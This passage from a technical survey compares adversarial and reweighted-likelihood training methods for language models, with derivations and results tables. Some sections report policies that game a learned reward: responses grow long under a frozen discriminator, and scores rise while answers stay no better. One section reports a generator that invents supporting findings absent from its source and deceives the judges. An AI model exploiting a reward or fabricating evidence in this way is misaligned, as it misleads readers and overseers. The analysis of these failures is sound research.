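p(a)π(b) / [ p(a)π(b) + p(b)π(a) ] = σ( log[p(a)/π(a)] − log[p(b)/π(b)] ).

The optimal score is therefore log(p/π) plus a constant for each prompt, and maximising its expected value lowers the reverse KL. MiniLLM can calculate this log-ratio directly, but GAD has to estimate it from samples. In Ye and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, the GAD student showed the expected mode-seeking behaviour, concentrating on part of the teacher's distribution, while the SFT student spread out to cover all of it.

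GPT-4o graded the responses in the main test. The results below are for a student with 14 billion parameters.

| Model | GPT-4o score | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| SFT on teacher's responses | 50.6 | 319 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |

GAD beat SFT on this test for all five students, and human annotators preferred it in most comparisons. However, the GAD student's responses were a third longer than the teacher's, and GPT-4o's grading prompt included level of detail as a criterion. The SFT student's responses also shared more short word sequences with the teacher's. These results suggest that people and GPT-4o prefer GAD's responses, but not that the GAD student's distribution is closer to the teacher's.

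### Learning to reason from expert answers

Reasoning models write a long trace z before their answer y, while most collections of expert answers contain no traces. MLE on the answers alone would have to maximise

π(y | x) = Σ over all traces z of π(z, y | x),

which has far too many terms to compute. An adversarial method only needs samples. The model writes a trace and an answer, the discriminator scores the answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of both.

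*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method based on this idea. A single language model acts as both policy and critic. As critic, it reads a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie.

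When the policy's answer is as good as the expert's, a critic that has to choose between them can only guess, which gives the policy a random reward. The tie option lets the critic avoid guessing. In the best setting on mathematics, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, so a critic that cannot tell the answers apart gets more reward by declaring a tie.

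| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| General mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO came close to RLVR on the number puzzle, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On general mathematics, where checking an answer may require solving the problem, RARO was about nine points behind. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the scores in the last row are not based on an objective standard.

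*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method that requires expert reasoning traces and can reward individual tokens within a trace. If all expert traces were positive examples and all model traces negative ones, the critic could learn only the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore add model traces that reach the expert's final answer to the positive examples. The negative examples are model traces that reach a different answer and expert traces with inserted errors. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the critic's probability that the reasoning is a positive example.

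They describe the method as needing no verifier, but on questions with one correct answer, comparing the final answer with the expert's provides the same information as a verifier.

R-AIRL can score a trace once at the end, at intervals or at every token. The best of these three versions beat SFT on the expert traces in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, although choosing the best version by its test result biases the comparison in R-AIRL's favor. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with one score per trace, 70.1% with SFT and 38.4% with a score for every token. Dense scoring adds more of the critic's errors to the reward, and training becomes unstable.

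Dense scores were better at finding mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B's token rewards fell within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Using the learned reward to choose among 16 sampled solutions also beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The learned reward can be useful even when optimising it directly works badly.

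### A discriminator limited to named properties

Developers cannot directly see which differences a neural discriminator relies on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator to eight properties of a response: its length, five topic proportions, and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The method, PARED, fits a logistic regression to these properties, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, so a developer can see how each property affects it. The demonstrations come from AI models, despite the paper's title, and are mainly 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult and child users.

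The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and measured how often a judge model preferred each trained version to the original, excluding ties. SFT on the demonstrations won 79.0% of comparisons, and PARED applied after SFT won 85.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trained the SFT model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses, won 82.0%. PARED's lead over DPO is within sampling error.

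The experiment also shows what happens when a discriminator stops learning.

| Properties available to the discriminator | Frozen during training | Refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Eight, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen discriminator had learned to give longer responses a higher score. During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator eventually scored the policy's responses higher than the demonstrations in more than 90% of comparisons. Refitting the discriminator kept the average response near 648 tokens, but removing length from the reward worked nearly as well. A developer who can see what the reward depends on may therefore find a much simpler fix.

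PARED did not always beat simpler rewards. After SFT, Gemma 3 4B won 75.9% of comparisons when trained directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, against 61.8% when trained with PARED. Those ratings also bring another model's judgement into a reward that is supposed to come from demonstrations.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, ask whether a discriminator can replace a verifier altogether. Their method is Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). It takes prompts with reference answers but no reasoning traces, and trains a generator and a separate discriminator, which they call the judge. Each round has four steps:

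1. The generator receives a prompt x and writes several reasoning traces, each followed by an answer y.
2. The judge receives x and y and outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. Its probability of A is the generator's reward. Answers in the wrong format earn zero.
3. GRPO updates the generator on the whole trace and answer, with a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point.
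4. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on the new answers and the reference answers to the same prompts.

The judge does not receive the reasoning trace, because the references have none and a trace would identify an answer as generated. As in RLVR, training therefore rewards good reasoning only when it leads to better answers. Unlike RARO's critic, the judge evaluates one answer at a time, writes no reasoning and can be much larger than the generator.

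Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks that have verifiers, which they used only to measure the results. In multiplication, a generator with 0.6 billion parameters multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, a 1.7B generator completes a Python file with an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. In the chemistry task, an 8B generator converts SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula.

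| Training | Multiplication (accuracy) | Countdown-Code (mean reward) | Chemical formulae (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| RLVR | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| Judge's probability × verifier | 92.5% | 0.854 | 77.6% |
| RAL, judge the size of the generator | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched RLVR on the first two tasks to within the margin of error. On Countdown-Code, a failed solution in the right format still earns 0.2, so the figures are not accuracies. If every answer had the right format, 0.878 would mean the generator solved about 85% of the problems.

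Training time also mattered. On multiplication, runs with the larger judges nearly matched RLVR after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the run with the 32B judge overtook RLVR by step 4,000, whereas runs with smaller judges levelled off or got worse. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines because it also has to learn its reward, so their results show that RAL can reach RLVR's level, but not that it can do so with the same amount of training.

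RAL clearly beat RLVR on chemical formulae, possibly because a verifier gives every wrong answer the same score. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, their rewards equal the group mean and the generator learns nothing from them. A judge can still rank a nearly correct formula above one that is far off. But SFT reached 94.5% on this task, far above every reinforcement learning method. Bou and colleagues suggest that the task needs little explicit reasoning. When a model can learn to produce the answer directly, a full reference answer gives it more information than a score.

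### Keeping adversarial training stable

SeqGAN already warmed up both networks and kept retraining its discriminator. The newer systems add replay buffers and limits on policy updates.

| Technique | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up before the game | One network is too far ahead for the scores to be useful | GAD's score for a 7B student fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without the generator's warm-up and to 49.0 without the discriminator's |
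| Refitting the discriminator | The generator exploits a fixed flaw | With a frozen discriminator, GAD's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens |
| Replay buffer | The judge forgets old flaws, and the generator returns to them | RARO's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without it |
| Limited policy updates | The generator changes too much at once | TextGAIL diverged without PPO |

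A replay buffer stores earlier outputs and mixes them into the judge's training data. TextGAIL's buffer instead supplies human-written texts to the generator. Bou and colleagues point out that doing the same for a reasoning model would require expert traces.

RAL also has an update gate, which skips the judge's training step when its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%. Without the gate, the judge could become so accurate that it gives every generated answer a reward near zero. GRPO would then magnify tiny differences between rewards that may be mostly noise. The gate limits the number of consecutive skips so that the judge does not fall behind. In the largest experiment, a slowly changing average of the judge's weights computes the rewards, so they cannot jump after a single update. Bou and colleagues do not compare runs with and without the gate or the averaging, so it is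 unclear how much either contributes.

Larger judges helped RAL, but in GAD a 3B student scored lower when trained with a 7B discriminator than with a 3B one (47.8 against 48.9). The gate may help explain this difference, since GAD has no gate to hold back a discriminator that is too strong. The tasks also differ, and checking arithmetic may benefit more from a larger judge than recognising a chatbot's style does.

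Bounding the reward prevents a few extreme scores from dominating an update. R-AIRL uses the log-odds of the probability a judge gives an answer, which have no lower limit. A probability of 0.0001, for example, gives log-odds of −9.2. Clipping the log-odds to a fixed range would bound the reward. RAL instead uses the probability itself, which always lies between 0 and 1.

This choice also affects diversity. Bou and colleagues cite a result by Damani and colleagues that, with a judge that is always optimal, maximising this probability minimises the Le Cam divergence,

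Σ_y ( p(y) − π(y) )² / ( p(y) + π(y) ).

In the AA/BB example, this divergence is the same for the model that covers both texts and the one that always writes AA. But a training update holds the judge fixed, so its gradient is the same as SeqGAN's, which favours the collapsed model. A bounded reward alone therefore does not prevent mode collapse.

### Surface cues and substance

A judge could succeed by noticing that generated answers are longer or use different formatting. Bou and colleagues argue that the game moves past such cues. Suppose an answer consists of surface features u and content v. The optimal judge's log-odds are

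log[ p(u)/π(u) ] + log[ p(v | u)/π(v | u) ].

Once the generator matches the references' surface features, the first term is zero and only differences in content can affect the reward. This argument depends on the generator matching those features and on the judge being able to evaluate the content.

The multiplication results support the argument. The judge guided the generator to 95% accuracy, which it could not have done by relying only on formatting. The judge's own accuracy fell towards 50% during training, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the correct product, and this correlation was stronger for larger judges.

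However, these tasks are a weak test of whether a judge moves from surface features to substance. A product or chemical formula has few surface features, as Bou and colleagues intended. The judges also received strong hints. The multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. The results show that a judge can learn to apply a criterion it has been given, which is easier than inferring one from examples. It may not even need to apply the criterion exactly, since a judge that checked only the last digit and approximate size of a product would still favour correct answers.

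TextGAIL's discriminator recognised sensible story endings, but PARED's frozen discriminator rewarded length. In some of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, the learned reward rose and the critic's accuracy fell while the policy's answers did not improve. When a discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's outputs from the experts', the policy may have exploited the discriminator's flaws rather than matched the experts.

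### Scientific abstracts

Open-ended writing is a better test of whether a judge can infer an unstated criterion. Bou and colleagues asked an 8B generator for a plausible research abstract. All 5,000 references were biomedical, but neither the generator's prompt nor the judge's mentioned this. The share of generated abstracts that Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted independently, classified as biomedical rose towards 100%. The judge had therefore inferred the field from the references, although a field is easier to recognise than sound reasoning.

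For comparison, the team trained another generator against a frozen Haiku judge, which picked the real abstract from a pair. The judge's prompt identified the real abstracts as biomedical. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 samples were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL, semantic diversity (the average distance between numerical representations of the abstracts) fell at first and then returned to about its starting level, so RAL avoided collapse in this experiment. But the starting level was that of the generator before RAL training, so this does not show that the abstracts became as varied as real biomedical research.

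The final experiment used grant titles from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32B generator wrote an abstract for each title, and a 235B judge supplied the reward. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to identify the generated one. The table gives their error rate, so 50% would mean they did no better than guessing.

| Source of the generated abstract | Human evaluators | Average of five LLM judges |
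|---|---|---|
| Generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| SFT on NIH abstracts | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The human evaluators, who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD, could not reliably pick out RAL's abstracts, but the LLM judges still did so about two thirds of the time. RAL's developer, Edison Scientific, made all of these measurements, and no independent group has yet confirmed them.

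The commercial models were not trained on NIH abstracts for this task, so the comparison with them is weak evidence about their general writing ability. The untrained generator is a fairer baseline. Human evaluators mistook its abstracts for real ones in 44% of cases and RAL's in 55%. The RAL figure has a margin of error of nine points, so this improvement may be partly chance. The gain with LLM judges is much larger than the sampling error.

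These abstracts also show how matching the data can conflict with staying faithful to the source. Bou and colleagues report that, as training progressed, the generator increasingly supported its hypotheses with preliminary findings. In one example, an abstract about acute kidney injury describes successful experiments on mice. Such findings make the text more realistic because real grant abstracts often contain them, but the generator had received only a title, which did not support the claim. The abstract deceived all five LLM judges and most of the human experts who read it. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the generator and the judge, which would let the judge check an abstract against its source.

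## Reweighting the training text without sampling from the model

Adversarial methods need fresh samples from the model throughout training, which makes them slow and sometimes unstable. It takes less compute to keep the fixed dataset and teacher forcing but weight some tokens or examples more than others. MLE gives every demonstrated token a weight of 1. Most alternatives give less weight to text to which the model assigns low probability, on the theory that it is noise or variation that the model cannot learn.

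### From the policy gradient to GOLD

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, derive such a weight from reinforcement learning. Their method, GOLD, starts from the policy gradient,

∇J = E over texts from π of Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Q is the total reward from position t onwards. This is REINFORCE with a separate score for each token, and estimating it normally takes rollouts. Importance sampling replaces the rollouts with texts from another distribution, π_b, and corrects for the change by weighting each token with a ratio of probabilities. If the texts are the demonstrations, the gradient becomes

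The policy gradient is the expectation, over texts drawn from π_b, of Σₜ wₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where wₜ = Πₖ₌₁…ₜ π(aₖ | sₖ) / π_b(aₖ | sₖ).

Pang and He then make two approximations. They keep only the last factor of the product, because the full product made training slower and more sensitive to its settings. They also treat the N demonstrations as equally likely, which turns the unknown π_b into a constant. This leaves

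Σ over demonstrations of Σₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the MLE gradient with each token multiplied by its Q and by the model's own probability for it.

Suppose the model gives two demonstrated tokens probabilities π of 0.5 and 0.01, and Q is 1 for both. MLE raises a token's logit in proportion to 1 − π, which is 0.50 for the likely token and 0.99 for the unlikely one, so the unlikely token's logit rises about twice as much. GOLD multiplies these values by π, which gives 0.25 and 0.0099, so the likely token's logit rises about 25 times as much. In practice, GOLD starts from an MLE model and can set a minimum weight of up to 0.2. A minimum of 0.1 raises the unlikely token's value from 0.0099 to 0.099.

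The simplest version, GOLD-δ, gives every demonstration the same reward. GOLD-s instead sets each token's reward to its probability under the original MLE model and adds up the rewards over the next few tokens, which favours references with conventional wording.

The weight also changes the training objective. Since π∇log π = ∇π, GOLD with a constant Q maximises the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, this sum is highest when the model always picks the most common next token after each prefix, not when it matches the data distribution p. The earlier exact-match score for translations is also highest when the model always picks the most common option.

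### Better scores and worse perplexity

Pang and He tested GOLD on writing questions about a passage, two kinds of news summarisation and German–English translation. These are the results for transformers, which started from pretrained weights for every task except translation.

| Task (metric) | MLE score | GOLD-s score | MLE perplexity | GOLD-s perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (BLEU) | 20.68 | 21.98 | 5.96 | 7.67 |
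| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 21.28 | 22.09 | 5.41 | 9.60 |
| One-sentence summaries (ROUGE-2) | 22.08 | 22.58 | 5.07 | 6.85 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 34.64 | 35.45 | 5.31 | 6.90 |

GOLD scores better on every task but has higher perplexity, because it gives very low probability to the reference tokens it stops fitting during training. The effect is larger in an older recurrent model for writing questions, where GOLD-s raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 and perplexity from 29 to 158.

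Crowd workers compared 200 pairs of outputs per task. They preferred GOLD to MLE by 38.0% to 28.5% for questions, 37.5% to 24.5% for news summaries and 35.0% to 21.5% for one-sentence summaries, and called the rest ties. The lead for questions could be due to chance. Workers judging the summaries saw the reference but not the article, so their votes are not evidence that the summaries were faithful to the article.

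Part of GOLD's gain may come from sharpening, as in Choshen and colleagues' constant-reward experiment. A sharpened model behaves as if it were sampling at a lower temperature. When the older question model sampled from its 20 most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, BLEU fell from 14.13 to 10.08 under MLE but only from 16.06 to 15.38 under GOLD. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because it never changes which token is most likely. A temperature effect therefore cannot explain GOLD's lead of almost two points under greedy decoding, but it may explain much of the larger lead under sampling.

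Pang and He acknowledge that GOLD reduces diversity, but argue that one good output is usually enough for tasks like these. They found that GOLD's summaries used about as many different words as MLE's. However, they measured this across summaries of different articles, and GOLD's likely weakness is a lack of variety among outputs for the same prompt.

### Dropping references that contain invented facts

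Low-probability text can also be unfaithful to its source. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening of a news article with its headline. They found that 35% of the headlines contained facts missing from the opening. One headline says a Microsoft product becomes available on Thursday, but the opening mentions no day.

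A model trained with MLE must assign probability to such headlines, because the forward KL forces it to cover every reference. The day can't be inferred from the text, so the model minimizes its loss by naming days about as often as headline writers do. The headlines it generates therefore resemble the training data but include made-up days that the source doesn't support.

Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so a high loss is a rough sign of an unsupported headline. Loss truncation uses this in three steps:

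1. Train on all the data with MLE until the losses become informative.
2. Estimate from the last 10,000 examples the loss that a chosen share c of them exceeds.
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above this threshold.

The aim is to reduce the total variation distance,

TV(p, π) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − π(x)|,

which runs from 0 to 1. Rare texts can barely affect it. In the earlier example where 99% of texts are all A and 1% are all B, the total variation distance is 0.01 for the model that only writes A and 0.63 for the MLE solution. If p_c is the data distribution after truncation, Kang and Hashimoto prove that

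TV(p, π)² ≤ ½ KL(p_c‖π) + 2c + c².

This bound helps only when c is small. The Gigaword experiments dropped 60% of the examples, and at c = 0.6 the last two terms add up to 1.56, although the left side can never exceed 1. The case for the method therefore rests on the experimental results. Dropping 60% also removes many faithful headlines. If 35% of all headlines contain new facts, at least 38% of the faithful ones are discarded.

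Kang and Hashimoto measured realism with HUSE, a score based on how well a classifier can tell generated headlines from real ones using human ratings and model probabilities. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance. HUSE also has separate scores for quality and diversity. Crowd workers also rated how much of each headline's information was in the article.

| Headlines | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Factual accuracy |
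|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, ordinary sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| MLE, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | – |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Human references | – | – | – | 3.63 |

Truncation alone improved quality and modestly reduced diversity. Its effect on invented content is less clear, because Kang and Hashimoto rated factual accuracy only when truncation was combined with rejection sampling, which generates many headlines and picks one from the most probable tenth. Beam search also looks for probable headlines, and it raised the MLE model's rating from 2.96 to 3.51 with no change in training. The combined system's further gain of 0.28 points may be due to truncation, the different search method or both. The combined system also scored higher than the human headlines,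 which is possible because so many of those contain unsupported facts.

### TaiLr and the limits of cutting the tail

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, also target total variation but weight individual tokens. The exact gradient depends on the data probability of each token, which nobody knows. Their method, TaiLr, substitutes a mixture of the observed token, with weight γ, and the model's own prediction, with weight 1 − γ. The loss for a token with model probability π is then

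−[ π / (γ + (1 − γ)π) ] log π,

where training treats the bracket as a fixed number. At γ = 0 the weight is 1, as in MLE, and at γ = 1 it is π, as in GOLD-δ. For the tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, γ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.91 and 0.09. TaiLr thus leaves plausible tokens almost alone and mainly discounts the tail. Like GOLD, it also puts a floor under the weights.

Ji and colleagues compared the methods on German–English translation and on writing stories from a title. Mauve measures how closely the distribution of generated stories matches that of human-written ones.

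| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Stories (Mauve) | Distinct four-word sequences | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 34.27 | 56.4 | 84.3% | 10.3% |
| GOLD-δ | 34.68 | 15.4 | 47.0% | 28.2% |
| Loss truncation | 34.48 | 45.4 | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| TaiLr | 35.05 | 64.6 | 85.6% | 9.7% |

All three methods beat MLE on translation, but GOLD and loss truncation did much worse than MLE on stories. GOLD concentrated on a few kinds of text, as its optimum would suggest, though this was the version without the learned reward. Because a text's loss is a sum over its tokens, loss truncation removed long stories from training, and the model then wrote stories that were too short.

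TaiLr worked on stories only with γ around 0.00001. At that setting, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 99.9% of its weight, and only tokens with probabilities near or below one in ten thousand lose much. The best objective for open-ended writing was therefore nearly MLE, and Mauve scores fell quickly as γ approached 1. A story can reasonably continue with many different words, so an unlikely word isn't necessarily a mistake.

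### GEM and the opposite problem

SFT datasets often contain a single response to each prompt, and MLE lowers the probability of every alternative, including good ones. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect those alternatives. For example, training on "I like coffee" need not make "I like tea" improbable.

Their method, GEM, keeps every demonstrated token but changes which other tokens lose probability. Its loss for a demonstrated token a is

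Σ_w q(w) [ log π(w) − log π(a) ], with q(w) ∝ π(w)^(1/β),

where w runs over the vocabulary and q stays fixed during each update. At β = 1 this has the same gradient as MLE. For smaller β, the distribution q is sharper than the model's, so the strongest competitors lose most and unlikely tokens lose less. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the demonstrated one. MLE changes their logits in the proportions −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. With β = 0.7, GEM changes them by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. Once the demonstrated token dominates, GEM also pushes less. If it has probability 0.9 and there is one alternative, the push is 0.04 instead of 0.10.

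Li, Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between π and q, but q can be computed from a formula, so GEM needs no second network and no rollouts. They prove that the optimum is π ∝ p^β, which minimises the reverse KL with an entropy bonus. Despite the reverse KL, this optimum is flatter than the data distribution. The following figures show the optimal predictions for a prefix with two possible next tokens, ignoring the floors on the weights.

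| Objective | Data split 60/40 | Data split 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 60/40 | 99/1 |
| GOLD-δ | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 62/38 | 100/0 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 57/43 | 96/4 |

Only MLE reproduces the data distribution. GEM's optimum is the same distribution an ideal MLE model would produce at temperature 1/0.7 = 1.43, so in theory GEM offers no benefit over sampling from an MLE model at a higher temperature. Any real advantage must come from how GEM learns from limited data.

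Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with MLE and with GEM on responses written by other language models. GEM raised output entropy from 0.42 to 0.76. On a programming benchmark, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5%, while ordinary performance hardly changed (32.7% with MLE and 32.6% with GEM). Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 1.5 points with MLE and 0.3 with GEM. These results show that GEM preserves useful variety and the model's earlier abilities, but they don't measure how that variety compares with that of human writing.

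### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and its independent tests

In 2025, policy-gradient arguments for reweighting SFT came back, this time for reasoning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the MLE gradient for a reference response y* as an average over the model's own samples:

E over y from π of [ 1{y = y*} / π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

Read this way, SFT rewards only an exact match and divides the reward by the response's probability. They argue that this division causes excessive gradients when the reference is unlikely, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss by π. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), does this for each token separately:

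−Σₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ), with the first factor fixed during each update.

The argument that dividing by π makes SFT unstable is weak. The model samples y* with probability π, so the division cancels out in the average, and SFT never draws these samples. SFT's log-likelihood gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 − π, which cannot exceed 1. DFT's update is the GOLD-δ update without the floor and the MLE warm-up, so the two share the same optimum. Wu, Zhou and colleagues discuss GOLD but object to its assumption that all demonstrations are equally likely.

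The measured gains are nevertheless large. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. These tests sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which favours a sharpened model, so greedy decoding might show a smaller gap. On a test of factual questions, DFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough independent test in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They minimise −π, an objective they call essentially equivalent to DFT, instead of −log π, and compare tasks that differ in how well the model already predicts the training text.

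| Task and model | Mean token probability before training | MLE | −π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

The gain in mathematics is therefore real, but it does not extend to tasks the model knows less well. When the model gives nearly every correct token a probability of about 0.01, those tokens get almost no weight and the model cannot learn. MLE also did better than −π on instruction tuning in low-resource languages, while −π did better on code. In general instruction tuning, MLE did better with a model of 3 billion parameters and −π with one of 14 billion.

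Ordinary MLE that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 is a much cruder method, but it worked about as well in mathematics, scoring 38.2% with the same 7B model. The benefit seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, which can be explained without policy gradients.

Other tests also found mixed results. In a controlled synthetic task, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT helped when the data were too hard for their quantity but had limited ability to fit very complex data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports poor results for DFT, but it proposes a competing method. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT optimises a tighter bound on a reinforcement learning objective than SFT does, but also finds fundamental limitations in DFT.

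### Prefixes that the data never contain

Like MLE, every objective in this family evaluates the model only at prefixes from the dataset, so none of them measures how well it recovers from its own mistakes. For example, Pang and He's MLE model generated the question "what was the name of the project that was not digitize to digitize?" No human question contains the prefix "the project that was not digitize to", so no weighting of human questions directly trains the model to continue from it.

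Reweighting can still make such prefixes rarer. Human ratings of the MLE model's questions dropped for questions longer than 14 words, while GOLD's ratings stayed stable. Pang and He attribute this to training on the model's own prefixes, but their approximation removed the factors that correct for the difference in prefixes. A simpler explanation is that a sharper model makes fewer first mistakes. The same may be true of TaiLr, which cut excess error, as Arora and colleagues define it, from 40.1% to 8.6% on artificial captions.

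These methods also cannot specifically penalize a bad output. As under MLE, a fluent falsehood that appears in no reference loses probability only when something else gains it. GEM reduces some alternatives more than others based on their current probability, not their quality. Offline IQ-Learn links successive predictions through a value function, but it also trains only on demonstrated prefixes.

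Adding the model's own correct solutions to the dataset helps only partly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 100,000 mathematics problems, kept the correct ones and trained on them with DFT, which raised the average score from 31.6% to 35.4%. This requires rollouts and a checker, and because it discards the wrong solutions, the loss still contains no information about their errors.

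## Matching occupancy measures with a value function

Reweighted likelihood treats each token in the data separately and ignores the states the model reaches when it generates text. GAIL accounts for these states by comparing occupancy measures, but it needs a discriminator and fresh samples throughout training. Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) makes the same kind of comparison without a discriminator. It computes a reward from the policy's logits, so it trains one network with one loss instead of training two networks against each other.

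*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) developed the method for control tasks. Trained on a single demonstration of how to move a simulated humanoid, its policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. Cundy and Ermon adapted the method to text, and Wulfmeier and colleagues turned it into a fine-tuning loss that takes little compute. Control and text differ in an important way, though, and the derivation shows how much of the method still applies to text.

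### From a game to a single loss

Let ρ_π and ρ_E be the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. The aim is to find

min over π of D(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π),

where D is a divergence and H(π) is the policy's entropy. As in f-GAN, many divergences have the form

D(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r of E over ρ_E of [ φ(r) ] − E over ρ_π of [ r ].

Here r assigns a number to each pair of prefix and next token, and the concave function φ determines which divergence D is. With φ(r) = r − r²/4, the best r is 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), and D is the χ² divergence, Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)²/ρ_E. The function r is high for pairs that the expert produces more often than the policy does, so it acts as a reward.

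The objective is convex in ρ_π and concave in r, so the order of the minimum and maximum does not matter. Swapping them gives

max over r of { E over ρ_E of [ φ(r) ] − max over π of ( E over ρ_π of [ r ] + H(π) ) }.

The inner problem is now ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, and its solution has a simple form. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward, including entropy bonuses, for writing token a after prefix s and then acting optimally. Let V(s) be the value of the prefix itself, and s′ the prefix after appending a. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations,

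Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′),
V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),
π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

The last equation is the softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. The logits can therefore serve as Q, and V is the logarithm of the softmax's normalising constant. Rearranging the first equation gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), so every set of logits corresponds to exactly one reward. The algorithm can therefore search for the logits alone, instead of searching for a reward and then a policy.

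The value of the inner problem is (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting prefix. Garg and colleagues found that estimating it from starting prefixes led to overfitting. However, along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …

V(s₀) = [ V(s₀) − γV(s₁) ] + γ[ V(s₁) − γV(s₂) ] + γ²[ V(s₂) − γV(s₃) ] + …,

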